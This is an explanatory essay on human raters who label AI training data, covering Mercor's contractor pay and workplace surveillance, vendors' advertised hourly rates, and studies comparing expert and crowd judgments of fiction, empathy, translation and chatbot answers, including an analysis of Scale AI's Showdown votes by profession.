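Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment company that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and moved into training data when AI developers asked it for professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour and a little over eight hours' at $16.

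Mercor's hiring process starts with an interview by an AI. The AI, named Melvin, interviewed a content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya on camera and asked specific questions about her CV. Weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and rubrics, and each task took hours. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

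Katya's later projects show that a rater's task can have little to do with her occupation. On her second project, she scored chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising English. The third project resembled the first, but she also had to defeat the model in the same amount of time, and it paid $8 an hour less. In a dataset sorted by occupation, all three sets of judgments would carry the label "content marketer".

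Mercor also ran projects that paid close to GlobalLogic's generalist rate. One of them, Musen, did work for Meta and had about 5,000 workers at its peak. According to a Forbes video on Dailymotion, they reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram. Ngo (2025) reported in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Mercor ended Musen on 11 November 2025 and soon offered the workers places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

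Mercor justified the lower rate by citing a steadier supply of tasks and a higher limit on weekly hours. But Wilkins reports in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* that a contractor who accepted it called the work functionally the same. Someone who had worked 40 hours a week on Musen would need to work 52.5 hours on Nova to earn as much.

Mercor closely monitors even experienced professionals on its projects. A television writer told Dzieza that the program Insightful recorded his working time to the second and prompted him to confirm he was still working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. He was afraid of losing his place for being slow, so he read instructions with the timer off and finished long tasks unpaid. Contractors elsewhere also complained to reporters about surveillance. Moneywise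 notes that some critics accuse the industry of misclassifying workers, because independent contractors should be able to decide when and how they work.

Vendors say they need monitoring software such as Insightful to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. But short deadlines can encourage people to use it. One retail specialist turned Insightful off as the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they could not handle, then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded human.

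OpenAI's vendors have had the same problem. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes audits by agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom were fired for using AI tools. It's unclear how common this is. But if lawyers and crowd raters take their answers from the same chatbot, their data will be more alike than their own judgments would be, and comparing the groups will understate how much they differ.

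### Advertised rates in December 2026

Press reports usually lead with the highest rates. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) mentions $100 an hour or more, and *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) mentions $150 or more. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a wider view by compiling the hourly rates that vendors advertise. On 4 December 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated rate.

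According to the job board, median advertised pay for roles open to US residents in the broad category of law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a 12.5-fold difference. Across ten kinds of work open to US residents, the best-paying vendor typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

| Field | Highest vendor median per hour | Lowest vendor median per hour | Vendors compared |
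|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay varies more by vendor than by field. The highest median pay for medicine is only 1.6 times the highest for software, but the best-paying vendor for finance advertises ten times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of this gap must reflect differences in the work. One vendor may want litigators with 20 years of experience and another law graduates, and they may hire in different countries. A developer who bought "lawyers' labels" from two vendors could therefore receive the work of very different people.

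These are advertised rates that a job board collected, not earnings. They exclude listings without a stated rate, and they don't show how many people a vendor hired, how many hours it gave them or what it actually paid. Dzieza writes, in a passage quoted by Longreads, that making decent money takes speed, luck, the right expertise and a good score on each platform's "unique and mysterious" productivity metrics.

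Unpaid time can considerably lower raters' real hourly pay. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. A quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would earn $11.76 an hour overall. More than half also took unpaid qualification tests. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, and it included few of the specialists sought in the highest-paying advertisements.

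The same survey suggests that a rater's legal status is a poor indicator of their layer. Independent contractors reported median pay of $20.50 an hour, full-time employees $21, and part-time employees $14.60.

### What pay can reveal about labels

Hiring and pay records show that the layers exist and that a rater's occupation tends to go with a particular task, wage and vendor. The records contain no labels, so they can't show whether the layers judge differently. A developer's existing data would not easily show this either if, for example, physicians write rubrics for one vendor at $180 an hour while crowd raters choose between answers for another at $15, because any difference could come from the task, pay or vendor instead of the rater's occupation.

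Specialists' high pay is some evidence that their labels are better, because developers can test the data they buy and have kept buying it. But pay also depends on what a person could earn elsewhere. A lawyer with paying clients is unlikely to rate chatbots for $20 an hour, whether or not her labels improve the model, while an unemployed lawyer might accept that rate and produce labels that are just as good. Vendors also have a commercial reason to advertise impressive credentials before anyone has measured their effect on the labels.

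Pay for similar work also varied, with no sign that the labels did. Super raters at GlobalLogic earned about a third less if they came through a subcontractor, and Mercor cut the rate by $5, about a quarter, when it moved people from Musen to Nova. Neither difference in pay made the raters' judgments proportionally less useful to the model, so the price of a label is weak evidence of its value.

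## Experiments in which different groups judge the same material

Several research teams have tested whether specialists and crowd raters judge differently by giving both groups the same stories, conversations or translations and asking them the same questions. Differences in prompts therefore cannot explain a gap between the groups' labels. These experiments are the strongest evidence that the labels differ, but weaker evidence about why.

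### Fiction by people and by AI models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether AI models could write as well as trained writers. They recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) or were studying for one. The writers imitated well-known novelists and essayists, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Their instructions included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of the content required. Three AI models that have since been superseded (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, which produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI passage on the same content.

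The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the pairs. The general readers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies, and the writers never judged their own work. The judges didn't know which passage came from a model. In one task, they chose the better-written passage in each pair. In another, they saw the original author's text and chose the passage closer to that author's style. Three writers and 19 general readers answered each question about each pair.

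The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Suppose readers choose the AI passage 60% of the time. The odds of an AI win are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the odds of a human win are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. If *p* is the share of choices that go to AI, then:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

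An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, a higher number favours AI and a lower one favours the human writer. The ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. On writing quality, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13, which means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. General readers had an odds ratio of 1.82, which means they chose it about 57% of the time.

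| Question | Readers | Prompted models: odds ratio (AI share) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (AI share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Experts | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Better written | General readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style | Experts | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Closer to the author's style | General readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

With prompted models, the experts preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI passages. A reward model trained on either group's choices would tend to give higher scores to the kind of writing that group preferred.

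The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On quality, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Two experts would give the same verdict on a pair roughly 70% to 77% of the time, depending on how one calculates chance agreement, and two general readers about 55% of the time.

The general readers shared a mild preference for AI prose, although they agreed very little about particular passages (kappa = 0.08). They favored it in 57% of 2,850 choices, which is well outside what random choice would produce, so the preference is a systematic difference rather than random error.

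### How fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut the books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such summaries back into the author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers had imitated.

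The experts now preferred AI writing too, choosing it 58% of the time on quality and 74% on style. General readers favoured it more strongly. The gap between the groups on quality fell from about 30 percentage points to 12.

This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed flaws that mainly the experts minded. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more AI-like, while general readers did not penalize them. The density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. Three measured features of style, including clichés, together accounted for about 25%, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

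This pattern fits the prediction that experts differ from other people mainly when an answer has a flaw that their training helps them notice. Loyalty to fellow writers is a weaker explanation, since the same experts chose the fine-tuned models' writing over their colleagues'. The comparison between the two parts is not perfectly controlled, though, because the first used 50 authors and three models, while the second used 30 authors and one model.

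*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) almost certainly reuses the earlier paper's expert judgments, so they should count once, not as a replication. Both papers report 28 expert judges, 50 authors, 150 prompted pairs and 90 fine-tuned pairs, with the same ethics approval number and the same kappas for the experts. The 2026 paper has 131 general readers instead of 516, and it is unclear whether the smaller group is part of the larger one.

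The second paper is still useful because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair instead of their individual choices. By this count, the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, compared with 73% of individual choices. A majority vote usually exaggerates a preference, which helps explain the higher figure.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also find no significant difference between experts and general readers after fine-tuning, whereas the first paper does. A majority of experts chose the AI text in 62.2% of pairs and a majority of general readers did in 68.9%, a difference of six pairs out of 90. The first paper used 2,160 individual judgments of quality, which makes a small gap much easier to detect. The groups probably still differ after fine-tuning, but by far less than with prompted models.

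### What different readers reward

Readers in the fiction experiment had to explain each choice in a few sentences. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote more (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often discussed the narrator's perspective, a character's inner life or how a particular image worked. One general reader complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. The complaint is reasonable as a comment on readability, but Wallace was known for very long sentences, so the reader was faulting the passage for imitating him faithfully.

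Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in taste across five combined datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher, and recorded which features the model relied on. A clustering algorithm then sorted the readers into two groups by which features their models relied on, without information about who was an expert.

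One group consisted mostly of business students and crowd workers, and the other mostly of critics and professional writers. Ten literature students were spread across both. In the first group, the most informative features included sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The AI stories that these readers often preferred had longer, more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, but scored as easier to read on an index that counts syllables.

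Thematic range, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more to the expert group. The stories experts favoured were less cheerful on average and varied more in mood, and their neighbouring sentences were less similar in meaning. A preference for less cheerful prose would conflict with training a chatbot to sound upbeat.

These results are weaker evidence than the fiction experiment because the two kinds of reader judged different stories. The business students compared film synopses by ordinary people with those of a small language model. Six critics compared synopses by the Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron with those of GPT-4. Readers chose AI in 58% of comparisons in the first dataset and 13% in the second, but Pron is also a much more accomplished writer than the average study participant. Readers also can't show a preference for a feature that hardly varies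 in the stories they are given. There were only 13 critics and professional writers in all, so Marco and colleagues' account of what experts value is plausible but still needs testing with both kinds of reader judging the same stories.

### Ratings of empathy

Fiction is partly a matter of taste, so experts and other readers might be expected to differ. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied empathy, which is closer to what people want from a chatbot. It compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to offer support.

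The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each, and each collection had its own framework for judging empathy:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, about whether the replies show understanding, stay relevant and are easy to read.
- EPITOME, which uses posts from mental health forums on Reddit, has three questions about warmth, interest in the person's experience and expressions of understanding.
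- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, mostly about how a reply would make the person feel, such as validated or cared for.
- Lend an Ear has six questions, including whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or dismissed the person's emotions.

Three communication scholars, who also co-wrote the paper, independently answered all 21 questions, producing 3,150 ratings. The researchers compared these with 2,844 crowd ratings, most of which earlier teams had collected. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

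The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but the results for the individual questions support 0.33.) Crowd raters also gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 components.

Leniency can explain some of the low agreement, but by itself it would not change which of two replies a rater prefers. Some of the other disagreements could affect that preference. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw the reply as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. In one conversation, the supporter said that everyone wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive, while four crowd raters put it in four different categories.

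The gap varied considerably between frameworks. The table averages the weighted kappas for the questions in each one.

| Framework | Crowd ratings per conversation | Agreement between experts | Agreement of crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Perceived Empathy | 2 to 4 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Lend an Ear | 2 to 11 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

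The crowd did best on EPITOME, even though only one person rated each conversation. These raters were eight Upwork freelancers who had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice annotations. Kumar and colleagues argue that training did not bring the freelancers up to the experts' level, because they were still worse at judging whether a reply explored the person's feelings. Their agreement with the experts on that question was 0.51, while every pair of experts reached at least 0.74. But on warmth, the freelancers agreed with the experts' median rating more closely (0.70) than any two experts agreed with each other.

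The result is hard to reconcile with the view that crowd raters can't judge empathy as experts do, but it doesn't show that an hour of training makes a freelancer equivalent to a professor. EPITOME's scale has only three points, compared with five or seven in the other frameworks, and the median of three experts' ratings is more stable than a single expert's rating.

### Earlier work on translation and hate speech

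In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations from 0 to 6. The translations came from a 2020 competition at WMT, a conference on machine translation. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, including two or three by people.

For English to German, the professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked one of the human translations below two of the machine ones. Linguists had deliberately paraphrased the text as much as possible in that translation, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. For Chinese to English, the professionals again ranked the human translations highest, while the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations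 seventh.

Crowd workers also distinguished less between good and bad translations. Their average scores for the ten German sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The crowd workers' narrow range could mean that they missed errors, because a fluent mistranslation looks fine to someone who doesn't compare it carefully with the original. It could also mean that careless raters gave every translation a similar score, so the experiment can't show whether the crowd workers lacked skill or effort.

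Researchers have since relied more on professionals. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that professional translators marked the errors in outputs from WMT's 2024 competition, and *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) used professionals who regularly did this kind of work.

Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared how crowd workers and experts, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, labelled tweets for hate speech. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, so they were stricter than the experts, whereas crowd raters of empathy and translation were more generous. One possible explanation for all three results is that people without training apply labels such as "hateful", "empathic" or "accurate" more freely, while experts require more specific evidence. None of the studies tested this.

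Activists differ from crowd workers in their beliefs as well as their knowledge, and later work has concentrated on beliefs and identity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs judged anti-Black posts less offensive, while raters who saw hate speech as more harmful judged them more offensive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites earlier research in which experts and crowd workers showed similar biases. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyzes 44,813 ratings and divides the raters by race, not by occupation or expertise.

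A comparison of occupations therefore needs to account for raters' age, gender, and views about free speech and harm. Otherwise, a difference in beliefs could be mistaken for an effect of the job.

### When expertise is only a box on a form

All these comparisons assume that the people described as experts have relevant expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) shows what can happen when researchers rely on people's own descriptions of their expertise. Hartmann asked 73 people to classify uses of "they" in Reddit comments as referring to a group, an unspecified person (as in "if anyone calls, tell them I'm out") or one specific individual.

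The participants included 41 native English speakers from Prolific who said they had skills in "English language" and 25 who did not. The other seven were local students who had done well in linguistics classes, nearly all of whom spoke English as a second language. All the participants were women aged 20 to 27, so gender and large differences in age can't explain the results. Each person classified 48 comments after reading the same explanation and working through ten examples.

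The self-declared experts were right 68.5% of the time, the non-experts 69.0%, and the students 80.8%. With 41 and 25 people in the two Prolific groups, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points between them, but a large advantage for the self-declared experts is unlikely.

Hartmann doubts that this means linguistics is useless for the task. More likely, Prolific's category was too vague, and many people who ticked it had never studied linguistics. This is a particularly clear example of the problem with uninformative job titles. A vendor that recruits "language experts" in the same way could pay for expertise and get ordinary crowd labels.

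The students' higher score is suggestive, but with only seven students, their lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant. Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped with the less familiar uses of "they". Still, the researcher had chosen the students for their results in relevant classes, which are a better test of skill than a profile setting.

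### Time, motivation and self-selection

Two groups given the same material may do different amounts of work. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared annotators from a WMT evaluation with a new group recruited under stricter requirements. Both groups used almost identical procedures to mark errors, but the new group found 3.34 errors per segment, about five times the 0.65 found by the WMT annotators.

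The better-qualified group also spent a median of 2.46 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for the other group. Dividing errors found by time gives about 1.4 errors a minute for the better-qualified group and 1.1 for the other. This comparison is rough because it combines average errors with median times, but it suggests that much of the gap came from the difference in time spent. Expertise may still have mattered, since trained translators may take longer because they notice more problems. To separate the effects of time and expertise, researchers would have to require both groups to spend the same time on each segment.

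Motivation differed in most of the other experiments too. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs and general readers about $15 an hour, so an expert who spent less than half an hour on each pair earned more per hour. However, the team excluded general readers who rushed or used AI to write their explanations, which should have removed the least careful. The experts in the empathy study had a stronger motive than money, because their names were going on the paper. Kumar and colleagues list unequal effort among the possible reasons for the gap.

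Unequal instructions may also explain some of the apparent effect of expertise. In the empathy study, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, with a median weighted kappa of 0.60. The researchers had given it an explanation of empathic communication and, for each collection, three conversations with expert scores. Crowd raters did not get the same help. If three scored examples are enough to get a language model to agree with the experts, they might also help people do so.

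Experiments can control for some of these differences. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a pool of 35 professional translators and 82 assessors who were not required to have a degree or professional experience in translation. All were native Russian speakers who had demonstrated advanced English and attended a session discussing worked examples before starting. Poor English or a lack of preparation would be unlikely to explain a gap between two such groups.

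People choose their careers, so creative writing students might have disliked clichés before their first class. Researchers could test the effect of training by randomly assigning crowd raters to a short course and measuring how far their judgments move towards the experts'. If most of the gap disappeared, a developer could train cheaper raters instead of recruiting professionals.

Each of these experiments compares people who have some specialist knowledge with people who lack it. None compares two professions, such as lawyers and engineers, on the same answers. The experiments support the claim that knowledge of a field can change a rater's labels, but they provide little evidence about whether occupation matters once knowledge is held constant.

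### Whether experts should be the standard

When crowd raters disagree with experts, researchers often describe the crowd as unreliable. Freitag and colleagues call the error marks of professional translators a "platinum standard" and judge other methods by how closely they match it. They chose that reference, so the crowd's low score against it shows that the two groups differ but doesn't by itself show that the crowd is wrong.

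In a translation study, Freitag and colleagues used two separate groups of six professionals. One group gave overall scores, and the other highlighted each error and classified it by type and severity. The two groups ranked the ten sets of translations almost identically in both language pairs. Others can also check a marked error, because translating "south" as "north" is wrong whatever the reader's taste.

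The writers in the fiction experiment agreed with one another much more than general readers did, but agreement alone is weaker evidence of good judgment. The writers had attended similar programmes, which may have taught them to admire similar things. They had also written the human passages, so the judges and the human competitors had learned to write in the same setting. A high kappa could therefore reflect shared schooling as well as shared insight, although this doesn't show that the writers' judgment was poor.

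General readers' taste could also be the standard for fiction, because they buy most of the books. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat general readers as broadly representative of the book-buying public, and cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. A literary magazine might reasonably want a model that follows experts' taste, while a publisher of airport thrillers might want one that follows general readers' taste.

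The case for treating expert ratings as the standard looks weakest in the empathy study. For the Perceived Empathy conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. Crowd ratings matched these people's own ratings better than the experts' did on six of the nine questions, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. If a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, the person who received it seems to be the best judge of whether it did.

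Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness could explain the crowd's success. People who have just received help may rate it generously to be polite, and crowd raters may be generous for similar reasons, so the two groups' ratings could match even if the crowd understood nothing that the experts missed. A reply can also feel good but be bad for the person, for example by encouraging them to blame everyone else. Expert judgment might be the better guide then, but the study did not follow people to find out whether the replies that experts preferred helped them more.

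Some of the answers scored as errors in the pronoun study were partly due to a flaw in the answer key. Hartmann wrote the reference labels and checked them with a colleague with expertise in linguistics, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.83. The instructions classed words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants marked them as generic, and their comments persuaded Hartmann to revise the categories for future work. Accepting the participants' answer on the three affected items would have raised the average score of the better annotators only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

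A stronger test would compare both groups' ratings with an outcome that neither group decides. Researchers could check whether readers finish a book, whether a translated manual leads to fewer mistakes, or whether people who received a supportive message feel better a week later. If experts' ratings predicted those outcomes more accurately than crowd ratings did, that would be a reason to prefer expert labels without relying on the experts' authority.

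## Votes from deployed chat systems, sorted by profession

None of the experiments with shared material compared one profession with another. Scale AI, one of the vendors that supplied InstructGPT's raters, can make this comparison with data from its chat application, where people from many occupations use AI models for their own purposes and occasionally vote between two answers. They all see the same screen and none are paid to vote, so instructions and wages are unlikely to explain a gap between professions. However, each person writes their own prompts, so a gap could reflect what people ask rather than how they judge.

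### How Scale collects votes

The voting system is called Showdown. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally offers users a comparison, which they can skip before seeing either answer. Users who accept see two answers side by side without the models' names. One answer always comes from the model they were already using, and the other from a rival that Scale selects. Users can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

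Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that the voters come from more than 100 countries and see free access to expensive models as a perk. About 89% have a college education and their median age is 31, so they are not a cross-section of the public.

Scale fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and adjusts for the length, formatting and loading time of each answer. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The adjustment is the same for all voters, so a profession with an unusually strong preference for long answers would still seem to prefer the models that write them.

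### Testing for an effect of profession

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 Showdown votes from May 2024 to November 2025. They took each voter's latest job title from a résumé and had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions. A résumé is better evidence of someone's profession than a box on a form, such as the one that failed to identify language experts in Hartmann's pronoun study. However, résumés can be out of date, and the language model may have misclassified some titles.

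The researchers then compared two statistical models of the votes. The smaller one left out the voter's profession, and the larger one added 209 terms for it. They don't explain the number, but 209 is 11 × 19, which fits a design that gives each of 12 professions its own score for each of 20 AI models, with one profession and one AI model as baselines.

To see which statistical model predicts better, a researcher takes the probability that each one gave to every actual vote and adds up the logarithms. The total is the log-likelihood, written ℓ, and better predictions make it higher. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference:

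$$LR = 2\,(\ell_{\text{with profession}} - \ell_{\text{without profession}})$$

Suppose a lawyer picks an answer that the smaller model gave a 60% chance and the larger model 62%. That vote adds 2 × ln(0.62/0.60), or about 0.066, to the statistic.

Extra terms always improve the fit to existing votes, because they can match patterns that arose by chance. If profession had no effect, each term would add one point on average, so the statistic would average 209, with a standard deviation of about 20. Gu and colleagues obtained 392.62, nine standard deviations above that average. When they also controlled for the prompt's topic, the statistic was 304.65, still almost five standard deviations above average. If the votes were independent, chance would produce a value that high only about twice in 100,000 tests.

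### How large the effect is

With more than 100,000 votes, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Gu and colleagues report the significance of the profession terms but not how much those terms improve the prediction of a vote. The calculations below, which are not part of their analysis, use the published statistics and assume that the test included all 108,176 votes.

The total gain in log-likelihood is 196.31, half of 392.62. Dividing it by the number of votes gives about 0.0018 nats per vote, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. Giving each answer a 50% chance of winning results in a log loss of 0.69 nats per vote, so the gain is about a quarter of one percent of that. The gain is the same as from knowing that an answer has a 53% chance of winning instead of assuming 50%.

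Part of this gain, an expected 209 points, comes from the extra terms fitting chance patterns. The remaining 184 or so correspond to a typical shift of two percentage points, from 50% to 52%. Controlling for topic reduces the shift to about one and a half percentage points. By comparison, creative writers and general readers differed by about 30 percentage points when they judged the same pairs of human and AI fiction.

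An average can hide larger differences. If the whole effect came from a tenth of the votes, the typical shift in those votes would be about six and a half points. The figures would also be higher if the test used fewer votes, for example because Gu and colleagues excluded ties.

Another way to judge the profession terms is the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. It estimates which model would predict new data better, with a penalty of two points for each extra term. One point corrects for the term's expected fit to chance patterns, and the other for the error that imprecise estimates add when predicting new votes. The penalty for 209 terms is 418, which is more than either 392.62 or 304.65, so a researcher using this criterion would leave out the profession terms in both tests.

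These results are compatible because a researcher can be confident that professions differ without having enough votes to estimate how people in each of 12 professions feel about each of 20 AI models. If the pattern stayed the same as data accumulated, the profession terms would start to improve predictions at about 123,000 votes, or about 236,000 with the control for topic. A simpler model, such as one that only separated software engineers from everyone else, might improve predictions with fewer votes. But a developer who used Scale's 209 estimates to predict the next vote would probably do slightly worse than one who ignored profession.

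### Repeated votes and other explanations

The standard version of this test treats every vote as independent, but many people voted more than once. A few people's habits could therefore be mistaken for a profession's preference, and Gu and colleagues don't describe any correction for this.

Showdown is less exposed to the problem than a pool dominated by a few prolific raters, like Anthropic's early one. About 60% of Showdown's users voted three times or fewer, according to Scale AI, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total. Even so, a modest correlation between one person's votes could produce a statistic as large as the 392.62 that Gu and colleagues found, even if profession had no effect. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten votes per person and a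 correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the statistic would average about 397. A correlation of 0.05 would bring the average to about 303, almost the same as their result after controlling for topic.

The actual correlation is unknown, but Showdown's design makes some likely. One of the two answers always comes from the model the user was already talking to, so people who stay with a favourite will judge that model repeatedly. Scale adjusts for the average advantage of the model in use but not for each person's loyalty to it. Researchers could test for the problem by shuffling the professions among people a thousand times, keeping each person's votes together, and rerunning the analysis each time. If 392.62 exceeded nearly all the shuffled results, repeated votes could not explain it.

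People in different professions also differ in age, country and language, and Gu and colleagues mention no controls for these. Age could matter in particular, because Prolific found in its own comparisons of AI models that age was the largest source of disagreement among the demographic groups it included.

As a vendor, Scale also has a commercial interest in the answer, because clients have more reason to pay for raters from particular professions if profession matters. Gu and colleagues end by predicting that "profession-aware" evaluation and training will become more important. This doesn't make their statistics wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them, because Scale has promised not to share the votes behind its rankings. (The promise mainly protects the rankings from companies that might tune their models to them.)

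### What people in different professions ask

The strongest rival explanation is that people in different professions use chatbots for different things. Gu and colleagues also studied 583,043 opening prompts from conversations without a vote. Software engineers asked for help with a problem in 71% of their prompts, compared with 52% for people in engineering and science. Problem solving was also the most common use among legal and policy professionals, but 32% of their prompts asked for writing, editing or ideas, and 29% asked for information.

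Even within one field, professionals and other people asked about different topics. The table shows the share of prompts that came from people who work in the field, first for the whole field and then for the topics with the highest and lowest shares that Gu and colleagues list.

| Field of the prompt | Share from professionals | Topic with the highest share | Topic with the lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
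| Health and medicine | 11.0% | Treatment of severe psychiatric disorders (24.2%) | Sleep and fatigue (2.5%) |
| Technology and software | 30.4% | Large-scale infrastructure (50.0%) | Building and running AI models (18.9%) |
| Law and policy | 3.7% | Pleadings, motions and briefs (16.6%) | Citizenship, visas and borders (1.5%) |

Professionals also asked harder questions in their own fields. Scale used a language model to grade difficulty, with "high" meaning that an answer required the knowledge of someone with an advanced degree. The model graded 61.2% of medical professionals' health prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' legal prompts as high. The gap between professionals and others was smaller in software.

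These differences weaken the control for topic. A surgeon who asks about complications after an operation and an accountant who asks about tiredness have both written health prompts. If one AI model is better at surgery and another at reassurance, the surgeon and the accountant may vote for different models even if they would agree about the same pair of answers. Differences in prompt difficulty can have the same effect. In Scale's earlier report, versions of Claude that reason at length before answering beat the ordinary versions on hard prompts but had little advantage on easy ones.

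Controlling for topic cut the statistic's excess over 209 roughly in half, from about 184 points to 96. A finer control, with separate categories for surgery and sleep and a measure of difficulty, might reduce it further. Scale already knows its voters' professions, so it could avoid the problem by showing a sample of them the same prompts and answers.

### Software engineers and coding

Gu and colleagues took 32,535 votes on coding tasks and ranked the AI models twice, once from software engineers' votes and once from everyone else's. Engineers rated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both with and without extended reasoning, higher than other people did. The researchers call the difference a "huge bump" but report no separate significance test for it.

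The difference is less likely to be an accident because it goes in the same direction for all four versions. But they come from one company and probably share a style, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. They also had at most about two months of votes, since their version names date from late September and early October 2025 and the data ends in November. Newer models tend to have less precise scores because they have fewer votes.

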